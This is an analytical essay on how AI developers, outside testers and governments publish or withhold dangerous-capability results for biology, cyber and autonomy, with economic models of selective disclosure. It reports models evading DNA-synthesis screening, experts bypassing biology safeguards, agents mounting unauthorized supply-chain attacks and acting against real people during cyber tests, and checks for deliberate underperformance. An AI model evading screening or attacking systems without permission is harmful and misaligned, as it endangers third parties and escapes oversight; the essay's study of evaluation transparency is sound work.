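SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that testers can publish a lot about biological risk without publishing instructions for an attack. The group tested several versions of the model, some with the full safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. In another version, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. A "railfree" version had neither the classifiers nor the training to refuse biological requests.

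With the classifiers off, the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. It improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized biological knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a distinct step up. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its ability rather than the help a typical user could get.

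SecureBio also published results that sound more dangerous. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders for sequences that could be used in a weapon. In one test, an AI agent tries to get around that screening. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Readers learn that a leading model is good at evading an important defense, but not how it does so.

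The most serious finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers off, refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening test. Earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions. In some cases Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although the same advice might have worked for the dangerous sequence. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, but SecureBio still considered the lapse important because an attacker might bypass the classifiers and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

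The timing resembled coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity. SecureBio got access on October 26 and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. The public report came out on December 2. By then OpenAI had fixed the lapse, so describing it gave attackers little help. SecureBio also published scores for the underlying ability, which had no such fix.

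So the norm in biology does not rule out publishing bad news. The report is also part of a series, which lets readers follow the trend. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that an earlier OpenAI model had already outscored every human expert on each of the group's knowledge tests. The series cannot show how much these abilities would help a real attacker. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that a model can outscore experts on written tests and still make little measurable difference to whether novices finish the work.

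### What three leading reports left out

Companies could safely fill many of the gaps in their reports' biology chapters. The best evidence is an October 2025 audit, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues. The auditors chose reports that were already among the most detailed available.

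STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test is about, what result would be worrying, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction and grading:** how many questions there were, what form they took, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability.
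- **Model performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baselines:** how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, whether anyone disagreed, and how long staff had to study the results before release.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by software, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. For most tests, two analysts first judged the report separately, and then all three auditors settled the differences. The auditors sent their judgments to the companies for comment. If a company said it had left something out for security reasons, they gave credit where an outsider had vouched for the missing material.

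Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports on at least one test, but only eight were ever met in full. No single report came close to combining the best practices of all three. On any one test, OpenAI's report on o3 met, in full or in part, at most 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

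None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The auditors singled out three of those criteria: a sample question, full details of how the company brought out the model's ability, and a concrete statement of what would have disproved the company's conclusion. The details could be sensitive, since a technique that gets more out of a model might also help an attacker. Withholding the other two is hard to justify, because a company can remove the dangerous parts of a sample question, and a statement of what would disprove its conclusion reveals nothing about weapons. In March 2025, shortly before all three reports came out, the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, recommended publishing one sample question.

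Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported the same virology test score, 59%, for o3 and an earlier model, o1, which suggested that the ability had stopped improving. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio's recommended format, published after the report, requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached a ceiling, which hid o3's improvement.

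Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When the auditors added human experts' scores from other studies, Gemini was ahead on three tests and possibly level on the other three. Without those scores, readers would probably have underestimated the model. But the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test and Gemini the easier one, so readers who saw the scores without knowing this might have overestimated it.

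The audit has limits. One of the three auditors, Tegan McCaslin, had led the work on STREAM, and deciding whether a report met a criterion took some judgment. The companies had written their reports before the checklist existed, so they had not promised to meet its criteria. The results cover reports from spring 2025, and the cards of late 2026 are much longer.

In a second review from the same year, the July edition of *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the advocacy group Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and praised Anthropic for a "high level of detail" in chemistry and biology. It counted more than ten tests across 16 pages of the Claude Opus 4 card, including an uplift trial and expert red-teaming, which the STREAM audit did not cover. A long report can still be incomplete. On the tests that the auditors did examine, the same card met at most 11 of the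 23 criteria for any one test, even counting those met only in part. The institute rated Google's level of detail as moderate and found no tests of this kind from the Chinese company DeepSeek for its R1 model. Differences between companies within one domain can therefore be as large as differences between domains.

Companies also revise their cards after release, when most press coverage has ended. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Later in September, it corrected scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. Anthropic updated its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after release, partly to credit an outside group's contribution to a virology test. These updates are good practice, but someone who read only the launch-day version would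 have missed them.

### Chemistry appears mostly in headings

OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 a joint rating of "High" for "Biological and Chemical" capabilities, but the headings for the main groups of tests in that section of the model's card mention only "biological capabilities". Other OpenAI cards follow the same pattern. The GPT-5.2 card, for example, has four tests in the joint category, on virology, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, and none of their names refers to chemistry.

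OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is a more striking example, because OpenAI tested that model specifically on scientific work. The joint category contains eight tests. Four cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, virology and knowledge of biological risks. The other four cover viral shells, protein function, how coronaviruses enter cells, and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. Chemistry appears by name under the model's benefits instead, where OpenAI reports on medicinal chemistry, so the company evidently can test a model's chemistry, at least for drug discovery.

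A test's name is imperfect evidence of what it covers, since a general test of laboratory troubleshooting could include some chemistry. Google used a question set with a chemical part in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But outside reviews also show the preference for biology. In the November 2025 edition of its comparison, the Future of Life Institute wrote that one company's tests in this category "prioritize biological capability evaluations".

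A joint rating for biological and chemical weapons exaggerates the chemical risk if models help less with chemical weapons. But if a model became dangerous in chemistry first, tests built around biology might miss it. The lack of separate chemistry results seems to come more from a shortage of tests than from secrecy, so chemistry is a poor example of companies withholding dangerous results.

### Cyber tests come closer to the real thing

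A cybersecurity tester can safely let a model attack real software inside a sealed environment, but a biologist cannot safely do the equivalent with a pathogen. Readers of cyber results therefore don't have to guess how the test relates to an attack, and they can learn more about real danger from one page of those results than from several pages on biology.

In September 2026, OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company reported that Astra, tested without its production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

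A perfect score on known flaws may partly reflect memory, since the model could have read about them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than the previous model at running its own code on the target. During the test, it also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI said it was disclosing both to the maintainers.

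These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, much stronger than a score on a quiz about hacking. But they do not show what every user can do, because OpenAI got the results on recent flaws with a special level of access, not the default version. A test of 20 flaws in one piece of software also does not show how well the model would do against a company's whole network.

OpenAI also published its conclusion. It announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, and said the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This counts against the idea that companies hide their most alarming findings. But the finding is also good advertising, because companies that want to find flaws in their own software will pay for a model that is good at it. A high score for helping with biological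 weapons would not attract customers in this way, so OpenAI's openness about cyber does not show how it would treat other alarming results.

### Autonomy: a conclusion without most of the evidence

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra rates the model on self-improvement, names the tests behind the rating and discusses how the ability might cause harm. The public record therefore does cover autonomy, but outsiders rarely see internal evidence of how much AI is already speeding up a company's research. This evidence bears more directly on the risk than any test score.

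METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can give an outsider extensive access even though little of what the outsider sees may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

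METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Progress on that index had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were closer to a factor of 1.3 or 3.

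The public got these conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", citing the risk of speeding up other developers. METR could describe the missing evidence only in general terms, as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

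The redactions matter because the published numbers can be interpreted in more than one way. When METR included models from all developers in its calculation, the speed-up at Anthropic fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models less to the tests than its rivals do. An outside researcher might want to use the redacted evidence to choose between these explanations, but publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

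METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. The public report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

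The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, and the numerical gap is tiny. But it sounded more certain than the private version and left out the possibility that would have worried readers most. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is one of the few cases in which an outsider has seen both versions of a risk estimate. The public version made the risk look smaller, though one case cannot show that this is typical.

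Outside reviewers with private access can still criticize a company's report. METR read a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages missing from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic also gave METR an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of faster research. METR (2026) still said in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crude to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk.

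An attestation of this kind depends on the company's cooperation. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

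## What government testers publish in each domain

Government testers don't sell models, so they should have less commercial reason than companies to withhold findings. But they usually depend on companies for early access to models, and they also have national security reasons to withhold findings.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. It has results for all five domains:

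| Domain | What the institute measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, compared with PhD-level experts | About 40% below the experts (2022) | About 60% above them |
| Chemistry | Score on a separate set of open-ended questions | – | Behind biology but "quickly catching up" |
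| Persuasion | Change in people's political views after they talked with a model | – | Larger models changed views more |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| | Success on simplified steps a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

The institute combined its results to show trends and did not name any model or company. Its charts mostly track the best score so far, so a reader can see that AI got much better at hacking but not whose model was best at it. The missing names matter most for safeguards. Experts needed 10 minutes to get around the protections against biological misuse on one leading model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A legislator deciding whether voluntary safeguards are good enough would want to know which company had the weaker ones.

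The institute withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and left out model names to avoid comparing developers. Naming a model with weak safeguards could also point attackers to it, though the institute did not give that as a reason.

### Biology findings without the basic numbers

The institute gave few details about some of its most worrying biology findings. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

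The institute did not publish the two groups' success rates, and odds are easy to misread. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, this result would mean about 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the rate. If half of the internet group succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 82%, less than twice as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if hardly anyone succeeded without it. Publishing the two success rates would have prevented this mistake without helping anyone make a virus.

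The institute also wrote that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (physical laboratory work) with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Those who used it more may have been more motivated. The institute did not say how many people took part, how many succeeded or how people without AI did. Hong and colleagues published all these numbers for their laboratory trial. The institute said it hoped to release more of its laboratory results later.

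The institute gave more context for its other findings. On autonomy, it noted that models still struggled with the later steps of copying themselves. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found none in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose.

On persuasion, the institute reported that training a model to be more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. But it also reported a reassuring result from a separate experiment, in which people who used AI to look up political issues ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. The institute published its large persuasion study in *Science* the same month.

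### Newer results, mostly on cyber

The December 2025 figures cover models released up to October 2025. The institute has since published much newer results on cyberattacks and named the models it tested.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

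The institute noted that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got a similar assessment, passing 71.4% of expert-level tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so a gap of about three points is weak evidence that either model is better. Because the institute published the models' names and scores, readers can see that two companies reached about the same level within weeks of each other.

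In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised the most important trend in the December report. It cut the estimated doubling time for the length of cyber task a model could complete from eight months to 4.7, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. Anyone still relying on the December report would have underestimated how fast the danger was growing.

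The May estimate has its own weaknesses. Only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the strongest models completed nearly all of them, so the test could no longer show those models' limits. The institute also restricted how much text each model could process, to keep results comparable over time, and said this understated the models' abilities.

### Forty-one posts, two on biology

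The AI Security Institute published 41 blog posts in 2026 up to November 25. Twelve mention cyber in their title or summary. Two belong to the institute's chemistry and biology category, and both are about biology. Two come from its work on human influence, but they deal with flattery and with whether AI systems admit to being AI. About ten concern whether models obey instructions and stay under control, which is the closest match to autonomy. Two of those ten also count as cyber. The count excludes research papers, so it understates the institute's scientific output.

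Six of the 41 posts name a model in the title or summary. Four assess hacking ability. Three of those cover one model each (Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3), and the fourth found two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The other two posts describe supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission in simulations, and Claude Mythos 5 attempted one during a real test.

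None of the six is about biology or chemistry. This is better evidence that disclosure norms differ by domain than the company reports provide. OpenAI may have said nothing about persuasion because it has no persuasion threshold, but the UK institute tests models in both cyber and biology, and in 2026 it named those models only in its cyber posts. The gap could still have other causes. Cyber abilities advanced very quickly in 2026, so the institute had more to report, and a count of posts cannot show how many biology tests it ran.

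The AI Security Institute also disclosed its own mistakes. On August 4, a week after discovering the problem, it published an *Incident Report* disclosing that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its blog carried no new assessment of a named model's hacking ability between late July and late November. Part of the reason may be that tests did not take place during the pause, rather than that the institute hid results.

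### What the biology posts cover

The two biology posts, both from October 26, are about specialized biological software. Scientists use these tools to predict the shape of proteins or design new molecules, and some developers keep theirs private to prevent misuse or protect their commercial value. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examines whether keeping a tool private still works when an AI agent can build its own copy from a description.

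In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents could reproduce published biological tools. The agents had training data, partial information about each tool and limited computing power, but no internet access. They reproduced some tools well but had limited success with a very complex one. The researchers found moderate evidence that some agents had partly memorized the tools during training. They advised developers to be more careful about what they publish, because even a partial description might be enough to rebuild a restricted tool. Their abstract names two of the three tools but none of the coding agents.

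The other post, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), is about a safeguard for models that anyone can download. Developers can leave data on viruses out of training so that the model learns little about them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that this made models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans. But someone with the missing data could restore this ability for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model they tested.

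The institute is therefore willing to publish bad news about biology, including how cheaply someone could undo a safeguard. But the public can't learn from either post how much a particular chatbot, such as GPT-6 Astra, would help someone make a biological weapon.

SecureBio, which helped the institute build the coding test, published such an assessment in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra. So the danger of the information is probably not the institute's only reason for not publishing. The institute may have promised companies confidentiality, or decided that sharing results privately does enough good. It says its chemistry and biology team gives its findings directly to leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments.

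### The American rules are secret too

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. It covered only cyber and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, a favorable result for American companies. The center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had also worked with the UK institute to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. Those tests covered biology as well as cyber, so both governments were once willing to name models in both domains.

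The US government has been much less open about the rules for its own reviews of new models. In early August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but it had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, described the group's complaint that officials were deciding which companies could release models and which customers could use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The government calls the framework voluntary.

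The government sent 132 pages of records in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus received a copy and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of document, including the framework and its legal basis.

On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld:

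- **The framework:** a seven-page document dated July 31.
- **A draft executive order on AI security:** another seven pages, which the government says cover the framework's legal basis.
- **Messages to AI companies:** 28 records, mostly emails, naming the "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before release.

The government gave several reasons, including national security, confidential business information and legal advice. It said that releasing the classified material could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

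The case for secrecy is strongest for the messages, because hackers would know whom to attack if they had a list of companies with early access to a powerful model. The case for keeping every line of the framework secret seems weaker. Even for biology, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers publish the question they are asking and the type of test they use. But the framework may describe specific dangers or weaknesses, and outsiders can't tell whether it does without reading it.

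None of the listed records is described as a test result. The public does not even know what the government asks companies to test, including whether the framework covers biology, chemistry and persuasion as well as hacking. A cyber office handles the records and bases part of its refusal on a cybersecurity law, which suggests but does not prove that the framework focuses on cyber.

### The dispute over British access

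British testers need access to American models. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US officials had tested them, according to a *Politico* report cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22.

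A senior US official told *Politico* that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gave another reason: the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before allies received the models.

On October 11, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request and that companies could again give the British early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor representatives for President Trump immediately commented.

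Even a short delay can matter, because an assessment that arrives after a model's launch cannot help the company fix problems beforehand. The dispute also shows that one government can affect what another government's testers can learn. If the British institute had published nothing on the September models, readers might have assumed it had found nothing alarming, when it might not have tested them before release.

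### Who sees the unpublished results

British officials and their allies may know much more than has been published. The institute had reached its faster estimate of cyber progress by February 2026 but did not publish it on its blog until May. Cyber has the fullest public record of any domain, yet even there insiders could have been three months ahead of the public while the trend was changing quickly.

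Many legislators who vote on AI laws have no access to confidential briefings, so private results do not reach them. Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, editor of the website *Tech Policy Press*, were among those who filed declarations supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Officials with access can also be poorly informed, since they know only what their testers were able to examine.

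Journalists have to rely on public evidence, even when it is old. On October 20, 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) covered a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency. It illustrated AI's abilities by saying that models did well on biology questions but still struggled to design plasmids (small loops of DNA) from start to finish. Both findings match the institute's report from the previous December, which covered models that were at least a year old by the time of the warning. McCallum may have seen newer evidence. The article probably gave readers too reassuring a picture of what the latest models could do, although safeguards may also have improved.

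The article is also evidence against a simple version of the distortion hypothesis, in which the domains with the most published results get the most attention. Biology made the news even though the institute had published no recent results on named models. *Transformer* had also led its coverage of the December report with biology, although the report contained striking results on hacking. In these two outlets at least, the limited public record did not keep biology out of the headlines, but it left readers with old or easily misread numbers.

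## What selective publication does to a risk estimate

A reader who sees only some test results can still estimate a risk well if they know how the testers chose which ones to publish. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in markets where a seller knows more than a buyer. Their models show when buyers can infer what a seller is withholding from the seller's silence, and when they can't.

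### Why silence can amount to a confession

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty. Being vague gains the seller nothing, so the seller might as well give the true number.

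Economists call this result unraveling. Smith explains it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* using students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and everyone above that has a reason to reveal their grades too. This continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain by revealing it.

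Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News*. Buyers in that model adopt "extreme skepticism". They assume that a seller withholds only very bad news, so the seller discloses everything. If this held for AI, nobody would need disclosure rules. Once outsiders knew that a company had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, they would assume that any unpublished result was very bad.

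The argument needs strong assumptions. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight, including that disclosure costs nothing and that quality has a single dimension. Danger tests badly violate the second assumption, because the same score can be bad news to a regulator and good news to a customer. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). Unlike a buyer of apples, a reader of a system card often does not know in which direction the seller would like to mislead.

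Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts about a product. The seller then reports the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An official who reads only the summary of a system card is in a similar position, since the company wrote the summary.

### How an innocent excuse protects bad news

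Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold even information that would not affect future earnings. One explanation is that investors may not know whether the manager has any news to report. Because a manager with no news can't prove that, a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

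Suppose that one in ten of the students has lost their transcript, regardless of grade, and cannot prove it. Employers must then allow for the chance that a silent student is an average student who lost the transcript. Even this fairly rare excuse stops the unraveling. Under the formula in Smith's notes, every student with a grade below about 2.48 stays silent, and employers treat all silent students as if they had a 2.48. If half the students had lost their transcripts, the cutoff would rise to about 2.83, and more students with low grades would stay silent.

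These employers are right on average, because the silent students as a group do average 2.48. About two thirds of these students are hiding a poor grade and average 2.24, while the rest lost their transcripts and average 3.0. Employers therefore overrate everyone who is hiding a grade and underrate most of the others. So withholding loses information even when readers reason perfectly, but it biases their estimates only when they misjudge how often silence has an innocent explanation, or ignore silence altogether.

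The unraveling also stops if publishing is a burden, but silence is then easier to interpret. If the burden of revealing a grade were equivalent to losing 0.2 points, every student below 2.4 would keep quiet, and employers would know that every silent student had a grade below 2.4.

The reason for silence also matters to investors. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a stock market in which shares trade below their expected value when investors know that a manager has news but finds it costly to disclose. When investors are unsure whether the manager has any news, the shares can trade above that value.

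### Honest secrecy and convenient secrecy

An AI company can withhold a test result by saying that publishing it would create an information hazard. Both a company that has found a real danger and one with a merely embarrassing result can give this reason, so the honest company's use of it makes the other's more believable. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a formal procedure for ruling on such claims.

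The students in the comparison lose transcripts regardless of their grades, but a test result is more likely to be hazardous to publish if the model has the dangerous ability. Under results-dependent disclosure, even an honest company publishes less after an alarming result. A reader who learns that a company has withheld a result as too dangerous should therefore usually become more worried about the model, whether or not the reader trusts the company. The exception is a company that withholds all its biology results as a matter of policy, because its silence doesn't depend on what it found.

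Withholding results can mislead people even if every published statement is true. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts. Outsiders cannot know whether this was the company's first attempt to reduce hate speech or the first one that seemed to work. The published paper would be the same in both cases, but the strength of the evidence would differ greatly.

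### Equal dangers that look three times apart

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose testers run 1,000 accurate tests in each of two domains, and 30% of the tests in each domain find a serious ability. The domains are equally dangerous and differ only in how often testers publish an alarming result.

| | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming results found | 300 | 300 |
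| Alarming results published | 270 (90%) | 60 (20%) |
| Reassuring results found | 700 | 700 |
| Reassuring results published | 350 (50%) | 350 (50%) |
| Alarming share of what readers see | 43.5% | 14.6% |
| Alarming share of what readers do not see | 7.9% | 40.7% |

A reader who takes the published results at face value will think the first domain is about three times as dangerous as the second. They will overestimate one risk and underestimate the other, although every published result is correct. Dranove and Jin describe a similar effect in credit ratings. If sellers shop around for ratings and disclose only the ones they like, the published ratings can be biased even when each agency's estimates are not.

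The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The first domain resembles a field where striking findings attract attention. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety tests, points out that researchers are drawn to publishing new and successful attacks, while failed attacks may never appear. The second domain resembles a field where alarming results are hazardous to publish. Cyber and biology fit these descriptions loosely at best. SecureBio, for example, has published several alarming results about biology.

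In both domains, testers leave out half of the reassuring results. They may think nobody would be interested, or they may not want to raise the subject. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. Even those with less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to disclose long-term harms, because the news would have hurt demand for every brand.

The bias depends on the ratio between the two publication rates, not on the total amount published. If testers in a third domain published only 10% of their alarming results and 10% of their reassuring ones, readers would see 30 alarming results and 70 reassuring ones, and would correctly conclude that 30% of tests find a serious ability. In the first domain, readers see more than six times as many results and still get the wrong answer. Counting pages in a system card or posts on a government blog is therefore not enough to tell whether readers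 are getting a distorted picture.

A reader who knows both publication rates can undo the bias. In the second domain, readers see 60 alarming results and 350 reassuring ones. Testers are 2.5 times as likely to publish a reassuring result as an alarming one, so the reader multiplies the 60 by 2.5. That gives 150 alarming results to 350 reassuring ones, so the corrected share of alarming results is 30%.

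With the same knowledge, a reader can also interpret a missing result. Testers in the second domain leave 590 results unpublished, of which 240 are alarming. A reader who knows that a test took place but sees no result should therefore put the chance that it was alarming at 40.7%, up from 30%. In the first domain the chance is only 7.9%, so a missing result there should lower the reader's estimate.

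This calculation works only if the reader knows that somebody ran the test. Suppose testers examine half of the models in the second domain, chosen without regard to how dangerous they are. A model with no published result then has a 34% chance of having the serious ability, not much above the starting figure. A missing result is now weak evidence because it often means that nobody tested the model.

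Few readers of system cards know any of these rates. It would take experiments to find out whether people adjust for unpublished results even when they have the information to do so. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that government officials who rely only on existing evidence will systematically neglect certain problems, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In the example, officials who divided their budget according to the published results would give the second domain about a quarter of the money, although it is just as dangerous as the first.

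### A true headline with missing details

A biased estimate is wrong in a consistent direction, whereas an imprecise one may be too high or too low, and the reader cannot tell which. More evidence reduces imprecision but not bias.

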